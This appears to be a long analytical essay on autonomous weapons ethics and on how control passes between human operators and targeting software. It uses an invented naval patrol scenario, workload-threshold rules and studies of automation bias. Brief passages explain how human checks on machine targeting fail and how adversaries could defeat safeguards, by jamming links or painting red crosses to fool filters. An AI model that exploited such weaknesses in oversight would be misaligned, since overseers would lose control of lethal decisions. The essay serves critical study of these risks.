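In response to these concerns, *War criminality* (2022), by the campaign group Article 36, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, rather than military vehicles, and on those that humans cannot meaningfully control. The distinction between people and vehicles is easy to apply, and it keeps machines from sorting human bodies into categories. However, the ban would still allow some autonomous weapons to attack tanks and kill their crews.

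### Judgement that nobody can specify in advance

The operator in the strait may have to weigh a supply launch against a ferry full of passengers. Critics argue that no machine could do this. They reason that a lawful attack requires someone to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, that no rule written in advance can settle every such case, and that a machine can act only on what people have specified. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defend the second claim at length, noting that thinkers of very different schools accept it. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought acts should be judged by their consequences, held that hardly any rule of conduct is free of exceptions.

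The last step looks weaker than it once did, because learning systems do not depend on explicit rules. Devitt and colleagues mention MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without having their rules in its code. But MuZero could play a great many matches and find out each time whether it had won, whereas no large record exists of proportionality decisions with known correct answers. A network trained on commanders' past decisions would learn what commanders do, including their mistakes. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly concludes that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents, because their coding restricts them.

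A better reply is that a commander can make the judgement beforehand, so the machine need not make it. The commander might decide that destroying any radar in a stretch of empty desert would be worth the expected harm, then leave the weapon to find the radars. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) gives the example of Harpy, a munition that circles over a limited area looking for enemy radars. The law places the duty to distinguish targets on the "Parties to the conflict", which normally means states. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* raises the useful question of whether a state could therefore discharge the duty by ordering that its machines attack only combatants and military objectives. The question carries some weight because ICRAC campaigns against robotic weapons.

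Deciding beforehand works only while the facts stay much the same. If the ferry enters the search area ten minutes after launch, the commander's calculation is out of date and the machine cannot redo it. The duty to use no more force than necessary raises the same problem. Alexander Blanchard, the British panel's guest speaker, and Mariarosaria Taddeo argued in 2022 that debates about autonomous weapons overlook this duty and what combatants owe one another. A boat that has turned for home with a failing engine still looks like an attack craft, though attacking it may be unnecessary. Better sensors would help detect the engine trouble, and a shorter search would leave less time for the ferry to arrive, but neither would enable the machine to judge whether an attack is still justified.

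### Killing as a system

Supporters of autonomous weapons often blame atrocities on rage and fear. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing has been calm and well organised. They argue that when an institution sorts people into fixed categories and breaks killing into routine tasks, its members come to see the targets as objects and lose the habit of judging for themselves. Machine selection sorts people and divides tasks in the same way, so it threatens the restraint that its supporters say it will improve.

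Their examples include British sweeps in the Second Boer War, which measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and the American body count in Vietnam. They also discuss the US drone programme, which began by targeting confirmed senior terrorists and ended up pursuing far less important people. To explain this, they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three conditions that weaken inhibitions against killing: authority approves it, routine leaves no moment to ask whether it is right, and the victims are dehumanised. A machine could contribute to all three, because operators defer to its apparent expertise, see only their own part of the task, and encounter the people it targets as data.

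This is a serious warning, but the evidence supports only part of the conclusion. Humans did the killing in all of these cases, without autonomous weapons, so the cases show that bureaucratic killing is dangerous, but the claim that machine selection makes it worse remains a prediction. The cases are also all ones that went badly, and they leave out systematic procedures meant to save lives, such as lists of hospitals that nobody may strike and legal checks before air raids. Renic and Schwarz accept that military organisation is not bad in itself and criticise "intensified" versions, where calculation and classification take over.

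If this prediction is right, keeping a human in the loop may not help much. An analyst who approves a long queue of software recommendations works under all three of Kelman's conditions. Better technology could make this worse by lengthening the queue.

Heller thinks that such critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and never panics. Schwarz and Renic (2025) answered him in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, part of a symposium on his article. They had already conceded in their earlier paper that human-centred systems fall short all the time, but they worry about a weapon that lacks even the capacity to relent.

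### What greater accuracy would change

The critics Noel Sharkey and Lucy Suchman object that the technology is too crude to distinguish targets or judge proportionality. Unlike several of the other objections, this one depends on the state of engineering. The objections also differ in which targets they cover.

| Objection | Would much better machines remove it? | Does it apply to a gun that shoots down missiles? |
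| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines confuse civilians with fighters | Yes, if the improvement holds in combat | Yes, if an airliner can look like a threat |
| Machines cannot act for the right reasons | No, but saving enough lives could outweigh it | Barely, since the gun does not aim at people |
| Classifying people for death violates dignity | No | No |
| Nobody can specify proportionality in advance | Partly | Rarely, over open water |
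| Machine selection makes killing systematic | No, and greater speed may aggravate it | No |

This fits navies' long acceptance of Phalanx. The responsibility gap is a separate objection. It arises when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm.

### What commanders owe their own soldiers

Before he co-wrote the argument about right reasons, Strawser made one of the best-known arguments for uncrewed weapons. His 2010 article proposed a principle of unnecessary risk, which says that a commander who orders a subordinate to do something worthwhile must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in some way that safer means cannot. Strawser argued that because an uncrewed aircraft can often do the same job as a crewed one, the commander has a duty to use it in those cases.

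The principle is hard to dispute, but Strawser was defending remotely piloted aircraft. A pilot in Nevada is already about as safe as war allows, and letting the aircraft choose its own targets does not make him safer. Supporters of machine selection therefore need another premise, such as that the enemy will jam the radio link or that there will be too many aircraft for human pilots to handle. Both are plausible. The drones over Zaporizhzhia reportedly gave off no radio traffic, so there was no radio link to jam.

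The principle also applies only when other things are equal, and only to means that neither violate justice nor make the world worse. The duty does not hold if selecting people by machine is unjust, or if it moves danger from soldiers to civilians. The principle cannot answer the dignity objection, because it assumes that the objection fails.

Some supporters also want to spare soldiers the psychological burden of killing. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes fatigue, distress and overload among drone crews, with slower reactions and more mistakes. This is a reason to improve their working conditions and shorten their shifts, but a more doubtful reason to let a machine choose victims, since distress about killing also helps make people hesitate before doing it.

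### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because soldiers commit many of their crimes and errors out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, which robots don't have. If robots did obey the laws better, he argues, refusing to use them would lead to more innocent deaths. His standard is the average human soldier, not perfection. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that he relies mainly on a US Army medical survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines who answered it agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

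In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting off speedboats, killing 290 people. Devitt and colleagues note that the ship's computers had correctly read the airliner's civilian transponder signal. Crew members mistakenly remembered a military signal and reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Software with no authority to fire might have saved everyone aboard by showing the captain the evidence that contradicted his crew's reports.

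Arkin's evidence of how badly people behave does not show how well a machine would do. A machine would not act out of anger, but it could still err because of bad data, unfamiliar weather or enemies who design images to fool its classifier. Machine errors can also occur together, because all copies of a program share the same blind spots, while those of soldiers differ. An enemy who finds one can exploit it in every machine that runs the program.

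The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that taking some of the humanity out of war might make it less cruel, since autonomous weapons do not feel frustration or seek revenge. But they also lack the pity that can move a person to intervene, as when Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between villagers and the American troops massacring people at My Lai in 1968 and helped end the killing. Blog of the APA says that a machine cannot commit a war crime and can only malfunction or make a mistake. But a war criminal could give orders to a machine, which could not refuse them on grounds of conscience.

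In a 2016 article, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend autonomous weapons on the basis of how risk is distributed, rather than how many lives are saved. Just war theory already permits acts that put civilians at some risk, and they argue that a new weapon must redistribute risk fairly between soldiers and civilians. They conclude that some autonomous weapons will meet this requirement, so a blanket ban is unjustified, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make them. Deane Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) also opposes a ban. According to Renic and Schwarz, he holds that these weapons reflect the intentions of the people who use them and can in principle comply with the ethics and laws of war.

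I would not call an error rate "low" without asking what it is a share of. Software in the strait might mislabel one boat in a hundred, whether fishing boat or attacker. If a thousand boats pass and two are attackers, it will probably flag both, along with about ten fishing boats, so five out of every six flagged boats are harmless. Simpson and Müller's conclusion can still hold, because it applies only to weapons that meet their condition. A weapon that fires at flagged boats would need a far lower error rate to meet that condition, and its supporters would need evidence from realistic tests to show that it had one.

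### A machine that can only refuse

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a much more modest use of software. Their "minimally just AI", or MinAI, deals only with what is forbidden. Devitt and colleagues give the example of a weapon that detects a red cross and diverts an unintended strike. Another is an anti-aircraft missile that stops itself from hitting an airliner like flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. "MaxAI", by contrast, is an ethical machine guided by what is acceptable as well as what is not, so it could pick out permitted targets.

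With MinAI, a strike goes ahead only if a human has ordered it and the software has not blocked it. The software can prevent a strike but cannot start one, provided that a diverted missile has somewhere safe to go. This avoids most of the objections to delegation, since people still choose the targets. It might also prevent mistakes like the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. The hospital had given American forces its location, so a weapon that checked its aim point against a list of such places might have stopped the attack without having to recognise a protective symbol.

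Enemies will adapt to a filter that blocks attacks on protected symbols. If a red cross stops a missile, they can cheaply protect an ammunition truck by painting one on it. That is perfidy, a war crime in which a fighter abuses legal protection to gain an advantage, but some armed groups have already used ambulances as car bombs. Designers could let the operator override the block, but after enough fakes she may do so out of habit, leaving real ambulances unprotected too. Locations are harder to fake than symbols, but checking them does not protect a moving ambulance.

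Most civilians carry no protective symbol. A filter that looks for the red cross would not flag the fishing boats in the strait, just as it would not flag a warship, and a filter that tried to recognise fishing boats would face the full difficulty of telling civilians from fighters. The danger is that people will treat the absence of a warning as clearance to attack.

Reliance on the filter could even cancel its benefit. Suppose that out of a thousand planned strikes, staff wrongly aim ten at protected sites, and the filter catches eight, so two get through. If the staff then check less carefully because the filter is there, and wrongly aim sixty, twelve get through, two more than with no filter. In this example the benefit disappears once human mistakes increase fivefold. An increase that large seems unlikely in a disciplined force, and MinAI looks worth building, as long as somebody monitors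 how the staff's own checks change once it is in use. It would not have helped at Zaporizhzhia, where the attackers reportedly meant to hit a petrol station.

### Would war become easier to start?

Even a weapon that never hit the wrong person could lead to more wars. Political leaders hesitate to fight partly because voters mind when their own soldiers die. Machines reduce those deaths, so leaders may hesitate less, including when they have no just cause. Barack Obama said that the American drone programme "starts giving you the illusion that it is not war" and that he had to impose reforms on it.

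The objection that protecting soldiers makes it easier for governments to go to war applies to everything that keeps soldiers safe, so it gives no special reason to worry about machines that choose targets. NATO used crewed aircraft when it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and it lost no one in combat. Low casualties also make it easier to fight justified wars, such as a war to rescue people from massacre. And there is something ugly about keeping soldiers in avoidable danger so that their deaths will restrain their government. Strawser's principle forbids it for any worthwhile mission.

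Participants in Canberra thought a side might feel less pressure to retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, because shooting one down kills nobody. For example, on 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due to begin. He said the strike would probably have killed 150 people, which was not "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Devitt and colleagues treat this as a case of how a leader explained a decision, which may not be how he reached it.

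Uncrewed aircraft may also make the first shot more likely. An Iranian commander said at the time that his forces had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American aircraft flying nearby. If that is true, the absence of a crew helped cause the incident as well as contain it. The restraint did not last, since the two countries were at war by 2026.

Letting a machine select targets also risks removing the time a person needs to reconsider a strike. The cancelled strike on Iran was lawful, according to Devitt and colleagues, and would presumably have passed any test of whether the targets were military. Trump stopped it because he thought the deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. A system authorised to retaliate immediately would not have left him ten minutes to make that judgement.

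## How control passes between human and machine

The software in the strait patrol starts labelling boats under a rule that somebody wrote months earlier, without anyone giving an order at the time. Two of the operator's tasks then move to the machine. A handover is the moment when a task passes from human to machine or back. Whether it is defensible depends partly on engineering details: what the software measures, which task moves, how the operator finds out and when she gets the task back.

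### From the first sign of overload to the return

The software needs a sign that the operator needs help before it takes over a task. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) divides the possible triggers into five kinds.

| Trigger | Example in the strait | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical event | A dozen boats leave the shore at once | Planners must foresee the event, and the trigger ignores how well the operator is coping |
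| Operator's performance | Unanswered prompts pile up | She has already fallen behind |
| Physiological signs | Her voice or eye movements change | People differ, so the software can misread them |
| Model of a typical operator | The plan assumes overload once eight boats are in view | It treats a novice and a veteran alike |
| A mixture of these | Many boats and several missed prompts | She may find the change harder to predict |

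*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) applies the Canberra workshop's method to a future command system that would estimate an operator's mental load from her voice and eye movements. In one invented scenario, voice software trained mostly on white, native English-speaking men wrongly rates other people as worse at coping with a heavy load. In another, an eye tracker mistakes an officer's involuntary eye movements for inattention. Both scenarios end in unfair decisions about jobs and promotion. On patrol, the same errors could take work away from people who were coping well, with a measurement that appeared to justify it.

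The rule must also specify which task moves and where it goes, since the software could send new work to another operator instead of to the machine. Gaetjens and colleagues expect such systems also to hold back less urgent information so that the operator can concentrate. This takes away her task of deciding what to look at, and she cannot object to a choice she doesn't know about.

The operator then has to find out about the handover, and an on-screen notice can distract her. In a preliminary experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues asked sixteen people to supervise a simulated aircraft and ground vehicle while watching for icons that moved on a map. They noticed 35 per cent of the movements while working on the aircraft task, but only 13 per cent when the ground vehicle's status bar flashed at the same time. A flashing message about the handover might therefore make the operator miss the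 movement of the boat that matters. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, stresses in a 2025 review of adaptive automation that pilots need to know what a system is doing and what it is about to do.

An operator can find it harder to take a task back from a machine than to give it up. Gaetjens and colleagues imagine a tired operator whose software takes over the job of assigning vehicles. The software is not allowed to reassign any vehicle the operator has already tasked, so it sends less suitable ones, and its choices get worse as fewer vehicles remain. The screen shows every assignment, but the operator is too busy to read them closely. By the time the operator has caught up and taken the task back, little can be changed without disrupting missions already in progress.

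Control can also return to the human without warning. In another of their scenarios, a cyberattack disables the software while one operator is managing 30 vehicles, a job that would normally need a team of about 120. The operator has not done the work by hand for months. Designers need to plan for the human to take over from the machine as well as the reverse.

### A rule with two thresholds

A common method uses two thresholds to control transfers in both directions. Let *W* be the operator's estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, *U* the upper threshold and *L* the lower one.

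- If *W* rises above *U*, the machine takes the task.
- If *W* falls below *L*, the machine returns it.
- If *W* lies between them, the task stays where it is.

Many thermostats work this way, switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it does not keep turning on and off.

Suppose the patrol's designers set *U* at 70 and *L* at 40, and let only route planning pass between the operator and the machine. When the operator plans routes herself, her workload rises by 25 points. These numbers are invented.

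| Minute | Event | Workload from her other tasks | Who plans routes | *W* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Quiet patrol | 20 | Operator | 45 |
| 1 | Boats leave the shore | 38 | Operator | 63 |
| 2 | One radio link fails | 50 | Operator, then software | 75, then 50 |
| 3 | The boats spread out | 56 | Software | 56 |
| 4 | Some boats start fishing | 42 | Software | 42 |
| 5 | She has identified most of them | 34 | Software, then operator | 34, then 59 |

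With a single threshold at 70, the system would fail in minute 2. When the software takes over route planning, her workload drops to 50, below the threshold, so the software gives the task back. Her workload then returns to 75, and the software takes the task again. The task could go back and forth for as long as the rush lasted.

The gap between the thresholds therefore has to be at least as large as the workload of the task itself, which we can call *c*:

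*U* − *L* ≥ *c*

The software returns the task when the operator's workload *W* is just below the lower threshold *L*. The task adds *c* to her workload, which rises to just below *L* + *c*. If that is above the upper threshold *U*, the software may immediately take the task back. Here *L* is 40, *c* is 25 and *U* is 70, so her workload rises to just below 65 and stays under the upper threshold.

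A wide gap can delay the return of a task to the operator, as it does in minute 4. She could probably plan routes again by then, since that would bring her only to 67, but the software keeps the task because 42 is still above the lower threshold. A designer who widens the gap to spare her constant changes also chooses to leave the machine in charge for longer after an emergency, though this hardly matters for route planning.

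### Which function moves

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can do into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. In the strait, these correspond roughly to pointing a camera at a boat, labelling the boat, proposing a strike and releasing a missile. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

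The scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives the human no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if she approves, and at level 6 it does so unless she vetoes it within a set time. If she misses the prompt, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. At level 10 it acts and ignores her.

The model helps describe what the operator lost during the rush of boats. Labelling, an analysis function, moved to the machine, and so did the decision about where to send the aircraft. Firing stayed at level 5, so an air force could truthfully say that a human still approved every shot, even though most of the reasoning behind the approval had moved to the machine. *Designing by Degree*, a paper on designing human-automation teams, similarly argues that many scales of automation fit poorly with the models of decision-making people use to reason about responsibility.

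The designers could apply the same two thresholds to target nomination, which is choosing boats to propose for attack. The operator would still approve or refuse each strike. A badly planned route usually wastes fuel or a few minutes, and she can correct it, but a wrong nomination could leave a fishing crew twenty seconds from death, with only an overloaded operator to prevent it.

Handing a task from operator to software also changes who checks whom. Suppose that over many patrols an overloaded operator nominates a hundred boats as targets and gets ten wrong. The software, acting as a second opinion, catches six of those errors, so four wrong strikes go ahead. If the software nominates the boats instead, it gets only six wrong, but the operator has little time to check and catches one, so five wrong strikes go ahead. The team does worse even though the software is better at nominating boats,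 because the operator is worse at checking. With other numbers the team would do better, so designers need to test the whole team, including the overloaded operator.

Another problem is that the threshold measures how busy the operator is, but not whether the software can interpret these boats in this lighting. A handover rule for target nomination would need at least some evidence about the machine as well as the operator.

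### Letting the operator delegate

In adaptable autonomy, the human decides when to change the machine's level of autonomy. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed in 2007 that operators delegate to machines much as a quarterback calls a play in American football. A short command stands for a plan that everyone has rehearsed, and the caller can give as much or as little detail as she likes. The research company Perceptronics Solutions (2007) describes such interfaces as putting the user in charge of the adaptation.

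Miller and Parasuraman recognised that an operator who specifies what she wants has more work to do, while one who leaves the machine to adapt gets more surprises. Both problems matter in the strait. Calling plays takes attention that an operator may no longer have, and people absorbed in a task do not always notice that they are falling behind.

In Allied IMPACT, a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, the operator calls a play such as "inspect a point" or "search an area", and the software suggests a vehicle and a plan. During a 2018 exercise, one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles. Gaetjens and colleagues calculate that this would otherwise take about 68 people, because each vehicle usually needs a team of about four. The exercise achieved its purpose of showing that the parts of the system could work together, but it did not show that one person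 can exercise the judgement of 68.

The choice of plays also limits what the operator can do, so she may have very little say over the terms of delegation even if she decides when to delegate. Gaetjens and colleagues imagine an operator who needs a drone somewhere urgently and finds a shortcut through civilian airspace, which air traffic control approves. A module that enforces flight policies blocks the route, the operator can't find out why, and the drone arrives after the mission has ended.

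A reasonable compromise would be for the software to detect that the operator is overloaded and suggest a play, which she accepts with a word. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* includes this kind of arrangement, in which human and computer exchange suggestions and approvals, as well as arrangements that give either one sole authority. The operator keeps the decision and has less work to do, as long as she can still respond.

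### What the experiments found

In their main experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had sixteen young adults each run twelve five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. Participants identified targets seen from an aircraft, steered a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls and watched for moving icons. In some missions they did everything themselves. In others, automatic target recognition came on halfway through, whatever they were doing. In the adaptive version, it came on only if they had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon movements.

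| Measure | No automation | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as rated by participants (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automation clearly helped. Participants noticed movements better and had a lower workload with the adaptive version than with the fixed one, though the difference on the questions was not statistically significant. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that automated help works better when it depends on the individual's performance.

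The study's own numbers make this conclusion doubtful. The trigger fired in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and in those 60 participants got the same help at the same moment as in the fixed version, so better timing can hardly explain a gain of 15 percentage points. One suggested explanation is that any change in the level of automation refreshes people's attention. A later experiment with simulated uncrewed aircraft found no significant difference in how well people did with a performance trigger and with a simple timer.

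The 2009 experiment also leaves out much of what matters for a weapon. Once the machine had started identifying targets, Parasuraman and colleagues no longer analysed how accurately any participant identified them. The machine kept the task until the mission ended, so the experiment didn't test how people cope when they get it back. The software checked each person's performance once per mission, which is very different from monitoring an operator continuously.

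Other studies point to drawbacks. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports an experiment that tested three rates at which the automation prompted operators to consider new plans. Rapid replanning raised their workload and made the whole system perform worse, which suggests a risk in having software ask permission for everything. In experiments on a simulated industrial process, Jürgen Sauer and colleagues found that people who controlled changes in automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Changes triggered by poor performance left people more tired and anxious, perhaps because losing a task felt like a reprimand.

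Gloria Calhoun, a US Air Force researcher, makes her preference clear in the title of her 2022 review of the field, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. The evidence comes from experiments in which nobody was asked to approve a killing. It favours giving an overloaded operator some help, but is much weaker on whether the machine should decide when to give it.

### Who may authorise the change

A computer that takes over a task acts on permission given earlier. In Allied IMPACT, command approves the autonomous functions in advance, as part of the system's design. Gaetjens and colleagues therefore treat these functions as authorised, and say the difference lies in who authorised them and when.

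A commander can sometimes consent in advance to handing over control. Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. His consent was good because he knew what was coming, gave a narrow instruction and arranged for the crew to untie him afterwards. A commander who reads the day's forecast and lets the software plan routes in the strait until six o'clock, whenever *W* passes 70, is in a similar position. An official who approves "dynamic task allocation" when signing off a design two years earlier lacks this foresight, because they do not know the mission, the operator or the enemy.

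Approving each step is also not the same as approving their combined effect. In the scenario of the tired operator, every vehicle assignment was routine and any commander would have allowed it, but together the assignments ruined several missions. Advance permission therefore needs to list the tasks that may be handed over and limit how much can be handed over, for example to one task at a time.

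The operator's consent matters less than it might seem, because a person's right to run her own life gives her no right to keep a military task she is doing badly. A commander may relieve an exhausted officer who wants to carry on. But a relieved officer knows she has been replaced, and someone else takes on the duty. The patrol's operator may not notice that control has passed, and people may still blame her for what happens next.

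When software proposes to take over a task because the operator seems overloaded, she needs attention to use a veto, which is what the software has just judged her to lack. If her silence counts as consent, the task will move because she was too busy to read the message, and if it counts as refusal, the task will stay with someone who cannot do it. She should keep the veto, though, because overload is a matter of degree, and an operator who has fallen behind on labelling vessels may still know that the software has been misreading trawlers all morning. Designers should not count her silence as agreement to anything serious.

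The better default when an operator doesn't answer depends on the task. Route planning can pass to the machine, because routes still have to be planned and a mistake is usually reversible. Target nomination should stay with the operator, or go to another person if she cannot do it. This costs money because a second operator has to be available, and saving on operators was much of the reason for buying the system.

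### When the radio link fails

An aircraft that loses contact has to act on its own, if only to avoid crashing. In Allied IMPACT, a vehicle that loses its link can finish its mission and return to a preset position. American engineers also developed a component that let vehicles coordinate with each other after losing contact, but the final system did not include it. A surveillance aircraft that finishes its search and returns on its own is unlikely to raise objections.

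Letting an aircraft finish its mission after it loses contact is more dangerous when the mission is an attack. Once the link breaks, operators cannot tell the aircraft that the target has surrendered or that a ferry has arrived, and they cannot call it back. An enemy can also break the link on purpose. If the aircraft is allowed to choose its own targets after losing contact, anyone who can jam the link can remove human control. Someone who wanted to cause a massacre and blame the air force could do so by jamming the link near a crowded harbour.

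The opposite rule, that an aircraft stops attacking when it loses contact, also gives the enemy an advantage, because breaking contact easily disarms the aircraft. This military disadvantage is still easier to justify, because the enemy gains protection from one aircraft and civilians do not lose the only person watching over them.

An exception may be justified when a human has approved a strike on a particular ship and the link fails a few seconds later. Finishing that attack is similar to letting a missile already in flight continue. The approval should expire quickly, perhaps after a minute in the strait, and should never extend to a new target. When communications are lost, the machine may therefore take over flying and searching, but not target selection.

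### Tasks that should not move automatically

Designers could lock some tasks to the human operator, so that neither a workload reading nor a lost signal can transfer them to the machine. The obvious candidates are nominating targets, approving attacks and releasing weapons. A named, authorised person could still reassign these tasks, but only by a deliberate decision.

The argument for automatic handover is that a machine may perform a task better than an overloaded human. This is persuasive for route planning, because one of them must choose a route and the better planner should do it. With an attack, there is usually also the option to hold fire. If neither the operator nor the software can properly judge whether a boat is hostile, the operator's overload is a reason to wait or to send an aircraft for a closer look.

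The operator's problem in the strait was the unchecked label, so locking only the trigger would not have helped. A useful lock would let the software sort boats during a rush but block any strike on a boat that a human had not looked at.

Locks also depend on the software around them working properly. Allied IMPACT has a module that leads the operator through nine steps before an attack, one of which requires command's approval. During the 2018 exercise, this module failed to update while an engagement was under way. Another module showed details of an engagement that the first did not appear to have approved. Allied IMPACT is a research prototype that nobody meant to deploy, but these faults are a reason to test the lock itself rather than only list it as a safeguard.

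### When holding fire costs lives

Missile defence is the hardest case for a lock. Suppose a missile flying at 700 metres a second appears 21 kilometres from a ship, which gives the crew 30 seconds. If they need 25 seconds to notice the missile, understand the display and approve the shot, and the gun needs another 10 to aim and hit, the missile will reach the ship first. Devitt and colleagues note that automatic countermeasures can stop attacks that people would be too slow to stop.

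A rule that forbids a defensive weapon from switching itself on can leave a crew unprotected. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx gun, but the crew had left it on standby, and such a rule kept it from switching itself on. Nobody can know whether the gun would have hit the missiles.

Some weapons must be able to fire without approval for each shot, but that does not mean authority should pass to them because an operator is overloaded. The Phalanx gun is an adaptable system because its crew switch on the automatic mode themselves, preferably before the danger arrives. The officer who gives the order can check whether airliners use the route and can answer for the decision.

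The *Stark* still shows what happens when nobody gives that order in time. A narrow exception could let the gun switch itself on against an object that is closing fast on the ship a few metres above the water, where no airliner flies. The threat itself would then trigger the switch, and the target would have nobody aboard. This rule would have excluded the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down a year later, which was thousands of feet up and climbing.

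The boats in the patrol example have crews, so the exception is much harder to extend to them. On the earlier invented figures, five of every six boats flagged as attackers are harmless. If each carries four people, firing at every flagged boat would kill twenty fishermen for each attacking boat stopped. Even as a count of lives, that could be defensible only if the attack were very likely to succeed and the supply ship's crew were quite large.

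Much better software would change those numbers, and a lock could then cause more deaths than it prevented. That would be a reason for a commander to consider removing the lock before a patrol, after reviewing the test results, and to specify for how long and against what. It would not justify letting the lock open automatically whenever *W* passes 70.

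## How working with a machine changes human judgement

A lock that blocks strikes on unseen boats ensures that somebody looks at each boat first, but not that they judge what they see. People who work with a machine tend to check less, lose track of what is happening around them and, over the years, forget skills they no longer practise. These effects have different causes, so training that corrects one may not correct the others.

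### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it against other evidence. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of resulting mistake. The operator in the strait makes an error of commission if she approves a strike on a trawler because the software labelled it an attack craft. She makes an error of omission if she ignores a real attacker because the software raised no alarm.

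Operators defer to machines partly because accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also describe a less innocent motive, "moral buffering". If a strike goes wrong, an operator who followed the machine can share the guilt with the people who bought it, so she may prefer to defer even when her own judgement is better.

Complacency is a failure to keep watching. An operator with automation bias believes the machine's label over the camera picture, while a complacent operator has stopped opening the picture because the labels have been right all week. High reliability makes both problems worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. After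 two hundred correct labels, the operator's attention probably is better spent elsewhere, but a wrong label looks the same as a correct one.

### Watching in place of doing

An operator who labels the boats herself learns which trawler turned back and which has not moved for an hour. If she only monitors the software's labels, she loses what psychologists call situation awareness, because she knows only what is on the screen now.

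Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, drew on decades of research in her 2017 article "From Here to Autonomy". She concluded that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its human overseer is to know what is going on and be able to take over when it fails. Failures become rarer, but people recover from them less well, so engineers cannot assume that total harm falls.

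The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already noticed a similar problem in industrial plants. Her "Ironies of Automation" (1983) points out that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave people the rest, which is often the hardest part of the job. In the strait, the software would label the boats in plain view and pass the operator the ones that are half hidden or behaving oddly. She would have less practice than her predecessors, who kept their skills up by labelling the easy boats too.

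Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues extend the point about practice to ethics. They treat ethical decision-making as a skill of noticing what matters, weighing it and acting on the result. They warn that people who keep leaving these decisions to software may lose the skill, a loss they call moral deskilling. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it, and testing it would require following people for years. The comparison with manual skill is also imperfect, because most officers have never had much practice at deciding whether to kill. They have always depended on training and exercises, which an air force can continue whatever software it buys.

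Time pressure can cause even an alert, skilled operator to make mistakes. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical pilot whose drones supply a rapid list of targets. One is a wrongly tagged civilian aircraft, and the pilot misses the error in the rush. Suppose the patrol's operator needs 15 seconds to open and read a camera picture and another 10 to review the boat's track. She has only 20 seconds, so she can't do both, even if she has been taught about automation bias.

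### What a human check is worth

Armed forces often present human approval as a safeguard without stating how many mistakes it stops. A simple formula shows why that matters. Let *N* be the number of recommendations, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that the human catches:

errors that pass = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them, or 5 per cent, are wrong. The human reviewer lets 10 errors through if she catches 80 per cent of them, and 35 if she catches 30 per cent. An outsider reading the procedure could not tell these cases apart, because both have a human in the loop.

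Reviewers also reject sound recommendations. If a reviewer rejects a share *r* of them, the number lost is *N* × (1 − *e*) × *r*. The catch and rejection rates below are invented.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (*c*) | Good advice rejected (*r*) | Wrong recommendations approved | Good recommendations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has time and evidence | 80% | 4% | 10 | 38 |
| Rushed | 30% | 2% | 35 | 19 |
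| Distrusts the software | 90% | 40% | 5 | 380 |

A reviewer who distrusts the software can cause deaths by rejecting good advice. When a supply ship is under attack, wrongly rejecting a recommendation could lead to the deaths of its crew. If the software identifies a contact as a ferry, an operator who rejects that advice may kill the passengers. Distrust looks safest if every recommendation is to attack, because rejecting a good one often means only a missed opportunity.

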